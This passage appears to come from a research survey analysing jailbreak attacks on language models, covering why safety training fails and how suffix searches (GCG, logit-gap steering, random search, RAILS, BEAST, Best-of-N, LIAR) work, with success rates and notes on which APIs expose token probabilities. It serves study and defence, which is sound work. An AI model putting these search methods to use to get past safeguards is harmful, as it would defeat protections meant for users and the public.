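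The graph-puzzle paper gives another example. It used four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, and trained an explicit and an implicit reward model to prefer agreement, using the same data and the same loss. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward model was still always right, while the implicit one was right about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, and it means that raising the reward of one phrasing had lowered the reward of others with the same meaning. So a model's implicit reward can be badly wrong even when the training data would have produced a good explicit one.

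### Unfamiliar prompts

It is tempting to take the paraphrase result as proof that implicit rewards fail on anything unfamiliar. The same paper's larger experiments don't support that. The researchers trained six models on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferences, and compared how often each kind of reward ranked new pairs correctly:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
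| From the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| With responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| On mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model when the wording of the responses changed, but better when the subject changed. When the two were trained on mathematics instead, both were close to guessing on other subjects. A jailbreak suffix changes the prompt and leaves the two example responses alone, so the implicit reward's known weakness with reworded responses mostly doesn't apply. That weakness matters more to anyone choosing y+. None of these tests used prompts written to attack a model.

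The better evidence about unfamiliar prompts comes from research on jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails, and one of them, mismatched generalisation, is close to Xie and colleagues' idea. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may have learned to follow requests written in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse them. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both had this weakness in 2023. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the related prediction that techniques a model resists individually should succeed in combination, and presents its compound attacks as evidence for mismatched generalisation.

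One would expect a reward gap near zero on such prompts, since safety training changed the model's behaviour little there. The misspecification account and mismatched generalisation agree on these cases, except that a training reward nobody applied to encoded requests hasn't necessarily failed on them.

Wei and colleagues' other reason, competing objectives, fits reward misspecification less well. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions that a refusal would break. Suppose a refusal earns 4 points for safety, and complying with the plain request earns 2 for helpfulness. If the extra instructions raise the points for complying to 5, the harmful answer earns the higher total reward.

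Xie and colleagues could fairly call this misspecification, because a person would still prefer the refusal. But it wasn't caused by noise or unfamiliarity. Both parts of the reward may be accurate, but safety may have too little weight. Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up won't solve this, because the objective is at fault.

They also give pretraining a separate role. In ordinary text, a refusal is unlikely to follow an opening that agrees to the request. In the log-odds formula, this effect comes from the reference model. A prompt that worked only by raising the log-odds of compliance equally in the reference model and the target would not change the reward gap.

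Wei and colleagues used their account to design attacks that succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated. This evidence has the same weakness as inferring misspecification from ReMiss's success, since a hypothesis can suggest good attacks and still be wrong about why they work. Their ablations are more convincing. One attack told the model to begin with an agreeable opening, and it stopped working when they replaced that opening with a plain greeting. Another banned the usual language of refusal, and it produced no harmful answers when they reversed its rules. So the content of the instructions mattered, not just their oddness. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on this work, describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

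### Refusals learned in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* offers an explanation in which the training reward may be entirely right. The researchers found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and that those tokens can strongly affect the rest. They forced base models, which had no safety training, to begin with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The rate of harmful responses from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers forced them to begin with more and more of a harmful answer.

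Reinforcement learning is unlikely to correct this, because it scores only responses that the model itself produces. The same paper points out that a model which always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for how it would continue one. The reward model might give such a continuation a very low score, but the continuation rarely appears in training to be scored. Supervised fine-tuning leaves the same gap, since people don't naturally write example responses that start with harmful instructions and then refuse.

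Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the pattern to how models learn. Supervised fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, p is small, so the increase is large. After "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model can guess much of the rest, so there is little left to learn. They prove that later tokens contribute almost nothing to training if the base model is nearly certain of them, and they extend the result to DPO.

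Lyu and colleagues found that real models aren't nearly certain of the next token. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, its probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. The push on later tokens would then be weaker, but far from zero, and they acknowledge that this supports only a softer version of their assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also blames weak learning signals at later positions, and argues that the problem affects supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO alike. Different training data can spread the effect out, though. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow, trains a model to write an assessment before it decides whether to answer, and the difference this training makes is spread over the whole assessment.

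Xie and colleagues could fit much of this into their account. Suppose a harmful completion has an implicit reward of −10, of which −9 comes from its first five tokens. Once a response has got past those tokens, only −1 is left to discourage the rest. Shallow training then means that the low implicit reward is concentrated in the opening, and a search that lowers the gap would naturally work there. The two accounts still differ on the origin of the problem, since the shallow account doesn't require the reward model or the raters to be mistaken.

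Models also seem to represent harm that they don't act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, it becomes easier to recognise as harmful from the model's internal state. The researchers read this state by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could then separate harmful answers from harmless ones very well, and much better than it could from the answer's own tokens. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it writes. But if a model can represent an answer as harmful while it goes on writing it, the failure may lie between recognising harm and refusing.

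Developers have the training reward, so they could test directly whether it is at fault. They would take prompts that had jailbroken the finished model and score a refusal and the harmful response with the reward model used in training. If the harmful response scored higher, the training reward would be at fault, as Xie and colleagues suppose. If the refusal scored much higher, the fault would lie somewhere between the reward and the finished model.

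### Behaviours that become rare but remain possible

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue that jailbreaks would exist even without any particular flaw in training. They prove, within a simplified framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. Training that makes harmful answers rarer without eliminating them therefore leaves the model vulnerable to attack.

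Their slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* put a number on it. For a suitable prompt of n sentences, the share of good responses is below

1 / (1 + exp(c × n − log(1/a))),

where a is the probability of bad behaviour without the prompt, and c measures how much each sentence shifts the odds. With c at 1 and a at one in a thousand, seven sentences bring the share of good responses below a half. If further training cuts a to one in a million, fourteen sentences are enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer has only doubled the length of the prompt.

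A model can be jailbroken even if its reward ranks every pair correctly by a fixed margin. Suppose the reward gap is 15 at every prompt, and the reference model's log-odds of refusing start at −4 and fall by 1 with each added sentence. The target model's log-odds then start at +11 and reach zero after eleven sentences. With more sentences, the model will probably comply, although the reward still ranks the responses correctly at every prompt.

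The theorem is a limited explanation of actual jailbreaks. It depends on how the framework divides a model's behaviour into good and bad parts, and it applies to a model with fixed weights. Wolf and colleagues suggest that steering the model's internal activations might be a remedy. The theorem also shows only that such prompts exist. An attacker still has to find one, and a score that can compare two suffixes is much more useful for that than a theorem about prompt length.

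## Search with token probabilities but no gradients

Several attacks search using only token probabilities, which are enough to compare two suffixes. Unlike ReMiss, these attacks don't train a generator or use a reference model. Their results show how well an attack can work with simpler scores, and how much GCG gains from using gradients.

### Closing the gap at the first token

Li and Liu based a search method on the logit gap, their measure of refusal at the first response token. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities. The increase in the logit gap during safety training is the one-token version of the reward gap. The match is not quite exact because Li and Liu take the highest-scoring refusing and agreeing tokens from two fixed lists, and the base model's highest-scoring tokens may differ from the chat model's.

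The lists also affect the size of the gap. On 100 requests, adding synonyms did not change the gap, because the highest-scoring tokens were already on the lists. Cutting each list to three tokens reduced the mean gap of Llama-3.2-1B from 12.7 to −0.3, which makes the model look about as likely to agree as to refuse, even though it refuses nearly all of these requests. Li and Liu therefore advise against comparing gaps between models with different tokenizers.

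The search ignores the base model. It looks for a suffix that brings the chat model's own logit gap down to zero, so its score is close to the log-odds of complying, measured on one token. In outline, the search

1. collects tokens that the model gives a fairly high probability after the request;
2. scores each one by how much it would narrow the gap if it alone followed the request;
3. adds tokens to the suffix in order of score until their total covers the gap.

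If the gap were 5 and the tokens scored 2.4, 1.7, 1.2 and 0.6, the search would take the first three, which total 5.3. It is fast because it scores each token once, but its weakness is that it assumes the tokens' effects add up. The correlation between a token's score and how much it narrowed the gap at its position in the suffix was 0.60 on Gemma, 0.42 on Llama and only 0.11 on Qwen. Li and Liu therefore also build suffixes from whole phrases and test different orderings. They end up with eight suffixes for each model family, which they find on its smallest model and use unchanged on the larger ones.

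The scoring formula contains two further terms, which Li and Liu describe as stand-ins for the KL penalty and the reward. Neither involves a base model or a reward model. One is the change in the refusing token's logit relative to that of a neutral word, and the other is the change in the agreeing token's logit. With the weights they use, the whole score simplifies to

2 × (fall in the logit gap) + (change in the neutral word's logit).

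A token's score is mostly the fall in the gap, counted twice. If the neutral word's logit didn't change, tokens whose scores added up to the gap would close only half of it.

### Random suffixes with an agreeing opener

Li and Liu end every suffix with a short phrase that typically opens an agreeing answer. They count an attack as successful only if a language-model judge finds that the response complies and stays on topic. With eight suffixes per request, at least one worked on 38% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and the test set. They tested 13 models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

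Those figures look less impressive beside the controls. This table gives success rates on AdvBench for five of the models:

| Target | Opener alone | One random suffix with opener | Eight random suffixes | Eight GCG suffixes | Eight logit-gap suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.7% | 67.5% | 88.7% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.2% | 68.7% | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| gemma-7b | 14.8% | 18.1% | 27.3% | 61.0% | 56.3% |
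| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5% | 11.7% | 24.6% | 55.0% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 37.9% |

On Llama-3.2-1B, a string of random characters followed by the opener worked on two thirds of requests, and eight such strings did almost as well as the eight suffixes from the search. The search made a large difference on the Qwen models, especially the biggest.

Averaged over all 13 models, a single attempt succeeded about 31% of the time whether the suffix came from logit-gap steering, GCG or random generation. The methods differed only when given eight attempts, with success rates of 76.9%, 64.7% and 54.4% respectively. Li and Liu attribute this to their suffixes tending to fail on different requests. The correlation between the results of any two of their suffixes averages 0.22, compared with 0.40 for GCG and 0.54 for random suffixes. They acknowledge that some of this variety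 comes from the design of the comparison, since their eight suffixes come from two search procedures with several objectives, while the GCG and random suffixes differ only in their random seeds.

A more direct test of the score compared it with choosing at random from the same pool of candidate tokens. On 50 requests, choosing by score succeeded 50% of the time on Llama and choosing at random 40%. The rates were 40% and 38% on Qwen, and 10% and 11% on Gemma. The score may have helped on Llama, but most of the attack's success there didn't depend on it.

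Li and Liu also report that suffixes which close more of the gap succeed more often. They warn that this is an internal consistency check, because their method optimises for closing the gap. The pattern also holds for random suffixes and a plain agreeing opener, which were not optimised to close it, but a ranking of only four strategies is weak evidence.

A different experiment avoids the circularity. Earlier interpretability research had linked refusal to one direction in a model's internal state. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing that direction without adding a suffix raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 60%, while a logit-gap suffix raised it to 52%. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing the direction raised the rate from 2% to 11%, while a suffix raised it to 25%. The suffix also moved the smaller model's state away from refusal along this direction, 2.5 times as far as a random suffix did. So the suffixes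 seem to act on something that causes refusals, although on the smaller model this direction accounts for less than half of their effect.

### Random search

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses a still simpler method, which appends a 25-token suffix to the request and changes it at random. In each round, the search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it makes the response more likely to begin with a particular word of agreement. The search can run for up to 10,000 rounds and restart up to ten times, although one run was usually enough.

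This score is the target likelihood of a single token, which Zou and colleagues had thought too loose a target for GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues search within a long handwritten prompt that specifies the answer's layout, which probably makes harmful content more likely to follow the agreeing word.

They tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the response the top rating:

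| Target | Handwritten prompt alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

Self-transfer starts the search for a harder request from a suffix that worked on an easier one. It doubled the success rate on Llama 2 without changing the score, much as a warm start had helped AdvPrompter. ReMiss reached only 10.6% on the same model in ten attempts. The conditions differed, because random search had a handwritten prompt and a separate search for each request. Still, random search broke Llama 2, the target on which ReMiss did worst, without using a refusal y+ or a reference model.

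The handwritten prompt mattered at least as much as the search. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt alone succeeded on every request. On GPT-4o, the standard prompt never worked, and adding random search barely helped. A prompt rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and search with self-transfer raised this to 100%. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG's suffixes, the standard prompt reached only 12% even with search and self-transfer, whereas a prompt built around an example reached 90% before any search. Random search seems to help mainly when the prompt already nearly works.

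When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times through OpenAI's interface, with the random seed fixed, the probability of the first token varied from call to call. This noise can mislead a search that keeps only improvements. If a poor suffix gets a high score by chance, the search keeps it and may then reject better suffixes that score lower. The full attack still succeeded on 96% of requests.

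### How much a gradient is worth

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) also drops the handwritten prompt. In each round, its attack, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), makes 1,024 randomly altered copies of the current suffix, scores them and replaces the suffix with the best copy, even if that copy scores worse. Accepting a worse suffix may help the search leave a dead end. RAILS also records every candidate.

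RAILS combines ordinary target likelihood with a stricter score. Suppose y− has four tokens, and the model's most likely choices match the first two but not the third. The stricter score counts the negative log-probabilities of the first three tokens but uses a large fixed penalty for the fourth. Making a later token more likely doesn't improve this score until the model's most likely choices match all the earlier tokens. AdvPrompter applies a milder version of the same idea by giving early tokens extra weight.

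When the search ends, RAILS picks 100 candidates from its record. Half have the best scores overall, and the other half are the best candidates from randomly chosen rounds. It runs all 100 on the model used in the search, has a judge read the responses, and keeps up to 20 successful candidates for the final test. An attack succeeds if any of these candidates works in that test.

Nurlanov and colleagues removed parts of the method in a test on Llama 2 7B. Each search scored 250,000 candidates with a suffix of 20 tokens, the same as GCG:

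| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random changes scored by target likelihood | 42 ± 4% |
| GCG | 45 ± 5% |
| RAILS without the stricter score | 77 ± 1% |
| RAILS with one final attempt | 78 ± 3% |
| Full RAILS | 80 ± 2% |

With equal numbers of exact evaluations, the bare random search and GCG performed too similarly to tell apart, so GCG gained nothing measurable from its gradient on this model. This agrees with an earlier comparison, which found nearly identical loss curves on a model hardened with SecAlign. A gradient could still help an attacker who can make far fewer evaluations. Gradient-based attacks are also improving, and AI agents now design some of the improvements. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from more than 30 published methods and produced one that succeeded on 80% of held-out requests against an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the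 best existing method.

Choosing among candidates raised success from 42% to around 80%, a far larger gain than using a gradient gave. But much of this gain comes from having more attempts. The model used in the search was also the target, so a judge had already read 100 of its responses before the "one final attempt". The 78% is therefore closer to ASR@100 than to ASR@1. GCG scores just as many candidates but submits only one. The fairest test would have given GCG the same selection step, which might well have closed most of the difference.

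In a separate comparison, about 78% of requests had a candidate that worked when the 100 candidates were the best-scoring ones from the 100 best rounds. Replacing half of them with candidates from randomly chosen rounds raised this to 86%, because the best-scoring suffixes were often near-copies and failed together. Li and Liu similarly found, with eight suffixes, that varying the attempts helped more than improving the score of each one. A judge that reads the responses can also reject suffixes that lead the model to agree and then refuse, which scoring by target likelihood doesn't filter out.

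### BEAST, a faster search

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presents BEAST, an attack designed for speed. BEAST builds the suffix from left to right with a beam search. At each step it samples several next tokens for every partial suffix from the target model's predictions, then keeps the partial suffixes that make an agreeing response most likely. ReMiss has a similar structure, but BEAST selects suffixes by target likelihood and runs a new search for each request.

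With a beam of 15 and suffixes of 40 tokens, BEAST scores about 9,000 partial suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, using a single GPU, it succeeded on 66% of requests in ten seconds, 89% in a minute and 98% in under three minutes. On Llama-2-7B it reached 9% in one minute and 12% in two. The high rates on three of the other models mean little, because those models answered at least 93% of the harmful requests without an attack.

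Sadasivan and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of five responses contained no refusal phrase. This rule is generous, but human raters who saw 50 of the attacks on Vicuna-7B judged 96% of them to be jailbreaks.

BEAST's poor result on Llama 2 may be due to its more limited search. It tests far fewer candidates than GCG or RAILS and can't change a token once chosen, whereas they can change any token at any time. Another possible reason is that BEAST draws its tokens from likely continuations, which keeps the text fairly readable but rules out many suffixes. The published results don't separate these effects. In the comparison by Nurlanov and colleagues, BEAST succeeded on none of the requests against Llama 2 and on only 12.2% against Vicuna. These figures depend heavily on the requests, the judge and the number of responses.

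### Prompts found on several models at once

Searching without gradients makes it easier to attack several open models together. GCG's gradient refers to tokens in one model's vocabulary, so it is hard to combine gradients from models that divide text differently. RAILS only needs a score from each model, and each can divide the same text in its own way. Nurlanov and colleagues used this to search on three open models at a time, then tried the suffixes on commercial models from 2023 and 2024:

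| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 and Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

RAILS's headline results, 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%, are the best figures in each column, so they come from two different sets of models. The transfer version of GCG reached 53.5%, 19.5% and 12.5%. RAILS has a clear lead on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, but not on GPT-4 Turbo. Its percentages fit a test set of 41 requests, so the difference on GPT-4 Turbo is nine successes against eight.

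Nurlanov and colleagues attribute the improvement in transfer to mixing tokenizers. In the table, adding Qwen to Llama 2 helped more than adding Vicuna, which shares Llama 2's tokenizer. But Vicuna was also trained from a Llama model, while Qwen comes from another company and was trained on different data. Any of these differences could explain why Qwen helped more. Nurlanov and colleagues also found that suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than longer ones, although longer ones worked better on the model used in the search. This suggests that long suffixes overfit to that model.

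Suffixes have transferred unevenly between models. Those that Andriushchenko and colleagues found on GPT-4 worked on every request against Claude 3 Sonnet and on none against Claude 3 Opus, a model of the same generation. The results on newer models are weaker. Li and Liu's suffixes succeeded on 5.4% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 4.0% for an agreeing opener alone, a difference that chance could explain. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 3.5% and 0.8%. Li and Liu's suffixes came from small models of other families, so the results don't show what a search on the target itself would find.

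### Which services still return probabilities

An attacker can search directly on a closed model only if its developer releases token probabilities, and fewer developers now do. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic has never returned them for Claude, and that Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Services that still return probabilities often give them for fewer tokens than before. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (July 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned probabilities for the first token, while the other closed models it tested either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

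The interfaces' documentation can suggest more access than a particular model provides. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists settings at both OpenAI and Google that return up to 20 likely tokens at each position. Some models don't support the setting their interface offers, including Gemini 3.0 Pro.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the widest count of model endpoints that return token probabilities. It tested OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned them for five tokens, xAI for eight and the other providers for 20. These limits matter less to an attacker when the endpoint serves an open-weight model, because anyone with enough hardware can run that model and see all its probabilities.

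Services that return token probabilities usually do so only for text the model has just written, not for a response the user supplies. An attacker therefore can't compute log π(y− | x′) for a whole harmful completion, or the reward gap that depends on it. The attacker can still see the probability of a particular first token if it is among the most likely few. Random search needs only that probability to score a prompt, so its score is better suited to commercial services than those of GCG and ReMiss.

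A limit of 20 visible tokens can hide the target token. When Li and Liu restricted their open models to showing the 20 most likely tokens, the agreeing token they were tracking was visible on 8% of requests for Qwen, 2% for Gemma and none for Llama. Without a probability for that token, an attacker can't tell a slight improvement from none. The limit was less of a problem for Andriushchenko and colleagues, because their handwritten prompt usually brought the agreeing word into the top 20.

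Logit-gap steering also became less effective under the limit. Its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.5% with all the logits to 36.5% when only the 20 most likely tokens were available for scoring, and to 24.5% when the suffix also had to be built from those tokens. If a provider withholds token probabilities altogether, as Anthropic does, an attacker has to search on other models or work from the text of the responses.

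## Search when only text comes back

An attacker who gets only text back can't compute the reward gap, which depends on the target's probabilities for y+ and y−. The service returns one response y, drawn at random from π(y | x′), and a judge's verdict on that response has to replace the score. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, define the attacker's problem as finding a prompt x′ for which

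judge(x′, y) = 1, where y is a response sampled from π(y | x′).

A verdict of "harmless" gives almost no indication of how close the prompt came to working. Measuring a 1% chance of success to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10,000 responses. GCG compares 512 candidates at each step, so a text-only version that measured each one this precisely would need about five million responses per step.

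Working only from text also has advantages for the attacker. A judge can recognise a refusal or a harmful answer in any wording, so the search no longer depends on how well two fixed strings represent all other refusals and harmful answers. Refusals often give reasons too, which can help the attacker write the next prompt.

### Repeated sampling

The simplest search is Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A program makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends the result to the target and has a judge rate the response. It repeats this, without using earlier results to choose later changes, until the judge reports a harmful response or the program has made N attempts.

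With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Asking Sonnet once, with the request unchanged, had succeeded on 0.6%. The attack also succeeded on 52% against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. The first 100 attempts were enough for 41% of requests on Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where they cost about $9.

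After 500 attempts, the attack with random changes succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the original request, depending on the model. But Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which changes worked, and the target models couldn't distinguish successful prompts from failed ones when given lists of both. The attack seems to work by varying the input widely, helped by randomness in how the model picks tokens. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes that randomness, lowered the success rate by between 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

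If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge mistook 1% of refusals for jailbreaks, with independent errors, 63% of 100-attempt searches would end in a false success against a model that never complied. Real judges can have higher error rates on difficult responses. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts, and the one that agreed with the experts most, GPT-4, counted 16% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged response by hand.

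Success rates over a whole set of requests don't rise as fast as this formula suggests, because some requests are harder than others. Here are two invented sets of requests, both with an average chance of 1% per attempt:

| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | One in ten at 9.1%, the rest at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

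In the second set, the attack soon succeeds on all the easy requests, and further progress depends on the hard ones. Requests vary in difficulty like this in practice, partly for reasons that different models share. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at between 0.6 and 0.8.

Their measured success rates roughly follow a power law,

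−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model. Sonnet's 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000 correspond to a b of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then roughly halves −log(ASR), which would put the success rate at about 88% after 100,000 attempts. For text prompts, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points.

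In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain where the power law comes from. Using the same data, they confirm that the probability of failure on each single request shrinks exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. They prove that the average over requests follows a power law only if enough requests have tiny chances of success. More precisely, the density of requests with chance p must behave like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. At any budget, some requests are then still hard enough to hold the average down. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, since the attack eventually succeeded on every request, and the attack's success rate rose faster than a power law.

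Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The failure rate then follows a power law when the number of attempts, N, is large. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the better of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes worked less often than an attack called ADV-LLM in a single attempt, but more often when each had 15 attempts.

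### A trap model of the curves

The trap model in *Escaping Alignment*, from September 2026, disputes the power law. It borrows from the physics of glasses, in which a particle escapes from a trap with a probability that falls exponentially with the height of a barrier. For one modified version of one request, the chance of a harmful response is

p = exp(−A − V/T), but never more than 1,

where T is the sampling temperature, A is a barrier that belongs to the request, and V is a further barrier that varies at random from one modified version to the next. Both A and the typical size of V differ between requests. Five numbers describe a chat model: an average and a spread for each of these two quantities, and the correlation between them.

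If the attacker draws one response per modified prompt, the success rate depends only on the average chance of success for each request. If that average is written as exp(−E), the trap model predicts that E follows a bell curve across requests, which makes extremely hard requests too rare to produce a power law. The exponent should therefore rise slowly as attempts accumulate. In the measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A rising exponent would also fit the fact that Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

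The fitted values suggest how much safety training lowers these chances. The average E was 0.72 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which corresponds to a 49% chance per attempt, and 4.40 for the chat version, which corresponds to 1.2%. The standard deviation of E also rose, from 0.32 to 1.76. For the chat version, a request two standard deviations harder than average has only about a 0.04% chance per attempt.

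At the largest budgets, the failure rate falls even faster, which earlier work interpreted as a change from a power law to an exponential. Under the trap model, this faster fall results from the size of the test set. The average over 400 requests combines 400 exponential curves, and once the attacker has made enough attempts to succeed even on the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures. Smaller random subsets of the data deviated from the predicted curve sooner, which supports this explanation. So an exponential decline at the largest budgets on a benchmark doesn't mean that the model would comply as quickly with harder requests from outside it.

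The trap model, fitted to at most 100 modified prompts per request, predicted failure rates at up to 10,000 prompts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. Feng and colleagues' distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This is good evidence for the bell curve but weaker evidence for the physics, since any mechanism that spread the chances out in the same way would produce the same success rates. Some more direct evidence for the barriers is that a linear readout of a model's internal state, taken after it had processed a modified prompt, explained 69% of the variation in V.

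Most of these experiments added noise to a model's embeddings, which a text-only attacker can't do. A check that changed characters instead of embeddings found the same structure. The experiments covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main judge was also poor, and for one model a human audit confirmed only 14% of the responses it had flagged as harmful. The audit confirmed 79% for a stricter judge, and the predictions held up with that judge too. The trap model doesn't apply to attacks in which one attempt guides the next.

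### LIAR and the best prompt-writer

Random spelling changes are one source of candidates. LIAR, the attack that Beetham and colleagues built, gets its candidates from a small language model that continues the harmful request with ordinary text. They ask what the best possible writer of such suffixes would be. Let ρ(s | x) be the probability that a writer produces the suffix s for the request x, and let ρ₀ be an ordinary pretrained model. The best writer maximises

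(average of R(x, s) over suffixes drawn from ρ) − β × KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀),

where R is an unsafe reward that is high when the suffix gets a harmful response. This is the RLHF objective with a prompt-writer in place of the chat model, and the same algebra gives the solution:

ρ\*(s | x) = ρ₀(s | x) × exp(R(x, s)/β) / Z(x).

RLHF makes a response more likely if people approve of it. The model that writes the suffixes is trained toward the opposite goal, so it becomes more likely to produce a suffix that leads the target model to a response people would reject. The KL penalty keeps the suffixes close to ordinary text.

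In Beetham and colleagues' theory, R is the target likelihood, which a text-only attacker can't see. But suppose R is the logarithm of the chance that the judge accepts the target's response, and β is 1. Then exp(R) is that chance, and

ρ\*(s | x) = ρ₀(s | x) × P(success | x, s) / Z(x).

By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of suffixes given that the attack succeeded. The attacker can sample from it without knowing any probabilities, by drawing suffixes from ρ₀, trying each one once and stopping at the first success. For this reward, repeated sampling therefore reproduces the best writer's distribution exactly.

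However, the best writer at this β isn't very reliable. Suppose 99% of suffixes work 1% of the time, and the other 1% work half the time. The first success is about twice as likely to come from a weak suffix as from a strong one, because weak suffixes are so much more common. Accepting a suffix only after two successes in a row is equivalent to setting β to one half, and strong suffixes then outnumber weak ones by 25 to 1 among those accepted. The attacker needs more calls to the target to get this reliability.

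LIAR draws its suffixes from GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters. Beetham and colleagues report that it produced its first suffix in 37 seconds, while AdvPrompter took 22 hours, nearly all of it for training. They counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, LIAR succeeded on 12.6% of requests to Vicuna-7b with one attempt, 53.1% with ten and 97.1% with a hundred. On Llama 2, the rates were 0.65%, 2.3% and 3.85%. As with ReMiss, the successes on Llama 2 were concentrated on a few requests.

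The variety of the suffixes mattered as much as their average quality. When the chat version of Llama 2 wrote them, a single attempt on Vicuna-7b succeeded 32.9% of the time, but allowing a hundred attempts raised the success rate to only 41.4%, presumably because many of the suffixes were alike.

Beetham and colleagues prove that the best of N sampled suffixes approaches the best possible one as N grows, with a shortfall of at most KL(ρ_best ‖ ρ₀)/(N − 1), where ρ_best is the writer that maximises the reward without a penalty. The shortfall is in the logarithm of a suffix's percentile rank among suffixes from ρ₀, not in the reward, so a small shortfall doesn't guarantee a suffix that works. If one suffix in a million works, the best of 1,000 will typically rank in the top 0.1% and still fail.

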